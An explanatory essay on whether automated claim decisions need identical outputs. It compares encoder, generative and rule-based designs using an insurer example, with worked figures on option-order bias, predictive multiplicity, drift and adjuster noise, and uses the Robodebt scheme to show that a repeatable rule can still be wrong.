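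The insurer downloads a generative model, records its hash, and writes a prompt that contains the exclusion for slow leaks, the letter, and the options A for "pay", B for "refer" and C for "refuse". The network runs once, a program applies softmax to the raw scores for A, B and C alone, and the insurer's cut-offs determine the decision from the resulting probabilities. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes this as one of the two usual ways to build an open decision model. The other uses a dedicated scoring layer.

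The scores will repeat if the insurer processes letters one at a time on the same machine and software. The insurer needs no training data beyond a few hundred labelled letters to calibrate the scores and set the cut-offs.

The system's consistency hides some errors here. Du and colleagues scored medical questions in this way with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, then changed only the presentation. Replacing the letters with numbers changed 3.5% of its answers, reordering the options changed 6.3%, and asking about each option separately, as a yes-or-no question, changed 12.4%. In Piccolo and colleagues' study, a small Qwen model chose the first option about one time in three, when an unbiased model would have chosen it one time in four. The insurer would always list "pay" first, so this kind of bias would never appear as variation between runs.

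The remedy is to score each letter with the options in all six possible orders and average the results, which takes six passes instead of one. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) combines this kind of averaging with a correction for the model's preference for certain labels.

Restricting the scores to three tokens can also hide that the model favoured a different token. For a letter complaining about an adjuster's manners, the model might give A a probability of 0.010, B 0.020 and C 0.005, and put the remaining 0.965 on words like "This" and "None". Rescaled to add up to 1, the three scores become 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14, which look almost the same as those for the burst-pipe letter. The insurer should log the total before rescaling (0.035 here) and send letters with a low total to a person. Tang and Zheng note that a chat-trained model's first-token scores can also disagree with the answer it would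 have written out.

### The options compared

The table is for a firm that runs and stores everything itself except the hosted model. The fourth column shows the one-pass design, and the last three show the other combinations.

| Demand | Encoder | Hosted generative model | Frozen self-hosted generative model, one pass | Generative model labels, encoder decides | Generative model extracts, rules decide | Generative model drafts rules |
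|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Short; firm holds all of it | Long; vendor holds part of it | Long; firm holds all of it | As for encoder, plus training labels and prompt | Form, quotations, rule that fired, prompt | Letter and rule that fired |
| Replay | Yes, within rounding | No guarantee; impossible after retirement | Yes, on the same machine and software | Yes; labelling need not be repeated | Rules always; extraction only if deterministic | Yes, exactly |
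| Version control | Firm decides | Vendor decides | Firm decides | Firm decides | Firm decides if it hosts the extractor | Firm decides |
| Regression test | One run per case; retraining causes flips | Several runs per case, on the vendor's timetable | One run per case and option order | As for encoder, on labels from people | Extraction and rules separately | One run per case |
| Usable confidence | Yes, after calibration | Often none for the rejected labels | Yes, after calibration and checks on option order | Yes, after calibration | None from the rules | None |
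| True reasons | Attribution, tested by changing the input | Written reasons may be false | Attribution, tested by changing the input | As for encoder | The rule, plus facts the person can check | The rule |
| Critical use under draft Annex 22 | Allowed if it passes the tests | Should not be used | Should not be used | Probably allowed | Probably should not be used | Not covered as a model |
| Hardest error to see | Confident answers on unfamiliar text | Silent change by the vendor | Bias towards a label or position | Mistakes shared by the labelling models | A fact the extractor missed | A phrase nobody thought of |

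## What identical outputs do not guarantee

Most of the insurer's options would let it replay a past decision, but this does little for the policyholder if the decision was wrong, because the system will only repeat the mistake. Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme with the same problem from 2015 to 2019, using arithmetic simple enough to check by hand.

### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and student benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office has only annual figures from employers. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures since 2004 and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman,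 describes how staff asked recipients for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from employers. They could spread an annual figure evenly over the year only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real earnings.

The new scheme, later known as Robodebt, made that last resort routine. Software sent the recipient the employer's annual figure for her to confirm or correct online. If she confirmed it or didn't reply, the software divided it evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and recalculated her benefit for every fortnight. Any payment above the recalculated amount became a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

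Take an invented benefit of $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman works from July to December, claims nothing, and then studies from January to June on the full benefit:

| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| July to December, 13 fortnights | $2,000 each | $1,000 each |
| January to June, 13 fortnights | $0 each | $1,000 each |
| Benefit due for each fortnight of study | $500 | $50 |
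| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit she received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had a year much like this one. Averaging could also produce errors in the recipient's favour. At the same rates, someone who earned $200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose $50 of benefit, but if her income were averaged to $100 a fortnight, she would lose nothing.

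Uneven earnings were normal among the people the scheme targeted. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the later inquiry, reports on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and 5 to 10% of parents. Of those with variable income, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

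From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of the people the online system had dealt with. These figures come from the overview of the Royal Commission's 2023 report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). In November 2019 the Federal Court declared in Amato's case that averaged figures could not establish a debt, and the government stopped relying on them alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, the 2022 Senate committee report that recommended a Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people.

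The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the regulator of Australia's banks and insurers, adds that the scheme's results were inaccurate and that it broke the legal rules for calculating income. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the method of assessing income would not change. A 2015 pilot also showed that only about 40% of people responded to the letters. On that evidence, 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate, according to passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former public servants had engaged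 in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015.

### What a replay would have shown

If an auditor had rerun 1,000 of the averaged debts in early 2017 with the same annual figures and dates, she would have got the same debts to the cent, because the rule was plain division, although the software had faults. The scheme would have scored very highly in an audit that tested only reproducibility.

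One recipient, whom Glenn calls Ms D, more or less ran this test. The system had averaged her casual earnings and billed her A$2,203. She asked online for a reassessment and, by her account, got a text message at 2 a.m. the next day confirming the original decision. Eleven days after her first request, an employee recalculated the debt from her payslips and reduced it to A$332.

Glenn's investigation went much further than a replay. He examined the rules and the matching of records, and concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". This was right in the narrow sense that the software divided correctly. He also criticised the letters, noted that the department had never estimated how many debts were too high, and suggested testing a sizeable sample. But ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Commission found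 that officials had misled his office about the 2014 legal advice.

Checking 50 averaged debts against payslips would probably have exposed the problem in a few weeks. Comparing the rule with the law would have been even quicker. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that the harms were predictable because the algorithm was so simple. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules available to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions for fairness as well as technical soundness.

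### Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

The error in Robodebt's rule was easy to state, but a well-tested model can be arbitrary in a way that is much harder to see. Training an encoder involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. Two versions that differ in these choices may be equally accurate overall and still decide differently about particular people, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*.

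*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) gives a formal definition. Let *R* be a model's error rate, *φ*_best the most accurate model and *ε* a small allowance. A prediction problem exhibits multiplicity if some model *φ* satisfies

*R*(*φ*) − *R*(*φ*_best) ≤ *ε*

and gives at least one person a different prediction from *φ*_best. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of how bad this is in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people on whom any single competing model disagrees with the best one. *Ambiguity* is the share of people who get a different prediction from at least one competitor.

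Suppose the insurer trains its encoder three times, changing only the seed, and each copy gets about 95% of the 2,000 test claims right. The second copy disagrees with the first on 80 claims and the third disagrees with the first on 100, with 30 claims in both groups. With the first copy as the baseline, discrepancy is 100 / 2,000 = 5% and ambiguity is 150 / 2,000 = 7.5%. Training more copies can raise the ambiguity but not lower it.

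Marx and his co-authors compared models trained on data about people whom COMPAS, the criminal risk score, had rated. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it on more than 17% of people, and for 44% of people the prediction depended on which of the similarly accurate models was used. These are worst cases, since the method searches for the competing models that disagree most with the best one. Retraining a model with a new seed should usually change fewer predictions.

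For text encoders, the best evidence is the study by Xie and colleagues described earlier. On a yes-or-no task, a new seed changed the answer for about one case in 12 without changing average accuracy.

Seeds can also change how a model treats different groups. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) trained encoders to recognise toxic text. For one of them, DeBERTa-L, the gap in error rates between religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 depending on the seed, while accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A firm can therefore train several copies and keep the one with the smallest gap, as long as it checks the gap again on new cases, because the small gap will be partly due to luck. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found similar, widespread disagreement among language models that classify toxic posts, where an arbitrary choice may determine whether a post stays online.

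Counting changed labels understates the problem for any firm that uses cut-offs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that have almost the same overall performance and make identical yes-or-no predictions, but one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender that refuses anyone above 25% would approve that person using the first model and refuse them using the second.

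If the claimant appeals, replaying the model will return 40.0% every time. Her refusal still depends on the random seed an engineer chose before training, which would be hard to explain in a letter to her. A generative model that samples its answers makes a new random draw for each letter. With an encoder, the draw happens once, in training, and affects every letter until the firm retrains. The insurer can find the letters whose outcome depends on the seed by running several copies trained with different seeds and sending an adjuster the letters on which they disagree.

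### A frozen model in a changing world

A frozen encoder gives the same answer to the same letter for as long as the insurer uses it, but the letters change, which is called *data drift*. By 2029 more policyholders may have a chatbot write their claims, and the chatbot may leave out the remark about a drip before Christmas. The right answer to an unchanged letter can also change, which people often call *concept drift*. If a new edition of the policy covers slow leaks up to $5,000, the insurer should pay many claims that it used to refer or refuse, but the encoder will keep referring or refusing them.

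A replay can't detect either kind of drift. The regression test can't either unless somebody updates it, because its 2,000 letters and their correct answers are as old as the model. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission similarly called the Robodebt system "extremely rigid" because its coded rules would stay in place until people changed them.

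Lenders commonly watch for drift with the *population stability index*, which compares the spread of scores now with the spread when the model was new:

index = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

Suppose 60% of letters used to score above 0.90 for "pay", 30% between 0.50 and 0.90, and 10% lower, and the shares are now 45%, 35% and 20%. The population stability index is 0.043 + 0.008 + 0.069 = 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 means the model may need rebuilding.

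The index can't detect a new policy clause, because the letters and scores stay the same. To detect one, the insurer needs people to check recent decisions, for example adjusters who recheck a random sample of automatically paid and refused claims each month. A generative model that gets the current policy wording in its prompt is easier to update, since replacing the wording may be enough, while the encoder needs newly labelled letters.

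### How much people vary

The adjusters whom the software replaces aren't consistent either. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made this the subject of their 2021 book *Noise*, and their best-known evidence is from an insurance company. Kahneman describes the design in an interview that Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes. The company wrote realistic, routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 specialists read a case and put a dollar value on it. To measure the noise, the researchers took pairs of specialists and calculated

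difference = |*a* − *b*| / ((*a* + *b*) / 2)

where *a* and *b* are the two values. The median difference was 55% for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% for claims adjusters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When the authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

Adjuster 311 paid $2,210 for the burst pipe. If a colleague had paid about $1,430, the gap would have been 43% of the average of the two payments, and half of all pairs of adjusters were further apart than that.

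The audit covered one unnamed company and used invented cases. It measured disagreement over amounts of money, so its 43% is not comparable with the 4.0% of duplicated posts that GPT-6 Luna labelled inconsistently. It didn't measure accuracy, because the cases had no known right answer. In practice, adjusters may also discuss a hard claim with a colleague or a manager, which would reduce the variation that reaches customers.

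In a study of judges reported in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In their article *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe a customer who got very different quotes from two offices of one firm and took the business to a competitor. Most customers never see a second quote. Kahneman thinks noise gets little attention because it shows up only in statistics (The Conversation, *Daniel Kahneman on noise*).

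### Accepting a known rate of variation

These results support an argument for generative models in regulated decisions. Regulators accept that adjusters disagree with each other, and few firms have measured by how much. If a generative model varies less than adjusters do, and the firm knows by how much, requiring identical outputs holds software to a standard that human adjusters have never met.

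The insurer can check the premise with data it already has, because two adjusters separately labelled each of the 2,000 test letters. Suppose they disagreed on 160 letters (8%), while two runs of a generative model disagreed on 40 (2%). One adjuster labelling the letters twice would also be more consistent than two adjusters, but the policyholder doesn't choose her adjuster, so the 8% reflects the inconsistency she faces.

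The 2% is harder to interpret. If a model gives a letter one label with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. The 2% could therefore come from 4% of letters on which the model is equally likely to give either label, while it always gives the rest the same label. At 100,000 letters a year, that would be 4,000 people. An average bound would not protect them, so the insurer would need a limit for individual letters too.

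If the model is equally likely to give a letter either of two labels, five runs will all agree with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. The insurer could therefore run each letter five times and send any with differing labels to an adjuster, which would catch nearly all of these letters and miss about 250 a year. The variation is useful because it shows which letters the model has no firm answer for. The insurer can get much the same information with less computation from an encoder's scores or from several copies of the encoder.

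Any such bound holds only for the version tested and for letters like those in the test. An unannounced update from the vendor could suddenly double the rate. The comparison with people also works only where a decision requires judgment. The law and a person's payslips determined the correct amount of each Robodebt debt, so any random variation in that amount would have been an error, whether it came from an officer or a model.

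Kahneman and his colleagues draw a different lesson from human noise, recommending rules and algorithms partly because they give the same answer every time. If a repeatable model is as accurate as the generative one, as it often seems to be for sorting text into fixed categories, the variation doesn't benefit the customer. The argument for accepting variation is strongest where the generative model is clearly more accurate than both the adjusters and the encoder.

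### Equal treatment, and mistakes that everyone shares

Identical outputs also matter for fairness. Two neighbours with the same leak and the same policy should get the same answer, and a system that pays one and refuses the other wrongs somebody even if it makes few mistakes overall. Kahneman says in McKinsey Quarterly that judges should be interchangeable and give the same sentence in the same case. Repeatability also stops a dishonest insurer from rerunning a claim until the model refuses it.

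The guarantee that identical inputs get identical outputs is a strong argument for a deterministic scorecard, because many applicants have the same values in its few fields. The argument is weaker for letters. Neighbours who write to an insurer about similar leaks will describe them in different words, and a deterministic encoder guarantees them the same answer only if their letters match exactly. To make sure it treats them alike, the insurer has to test whether rewording a letter, or changing the name at the bottom, changes the outcome. Both an encoder and a generative model can fail that test.

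Repeatability has another advantage, which is that it makes mistakes easier to find. Suppose adjusters underpay claims by $20 on average, with individual payments scattered around that by a standard deviation of $400, while a model underpays every claim by exactly $150. A standard measure of error adds the two components:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (standard deviation)²

The adjusters' mean squared error is 20² + 400² = 160,400 and the model's is 150² = 22,500, so the model is about seven times better by this measure. But over 10,000 claims, the model's errors cost policyholders $1.5 million and the adjusters' errors cost them $200,000, because the adjusters' overpayments and underpayments mostly cancel out.

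On the other hand, an auditor who rechecked ten of the model's payments would find each of them $150 short. She would need about 1,600 files to distinguish the adjusters' $20 shortfall from chance. Once she found the model's error, the insurer could correct the program and use its records to work out what it owed each policyholder. Adjusters would need retraining one by one, and the insurer would have to reopen their old files to find the wrong ones. A generative model falls in between. One edit to its prompt applies to every later claim, but a wrong refusal may disappear when the auditor reruns the claim, and the insurer may then dismiss it as a fluke.

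For years, every debt that Robodebt calculated by averaging had the same flaw, so after the court's declaration the government could refund hundreds of thousands of people without arguing each case. It could have refunded them much earlier. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had been setting aside individual debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected the cases it lost but kept averaging everyone else's earnings.
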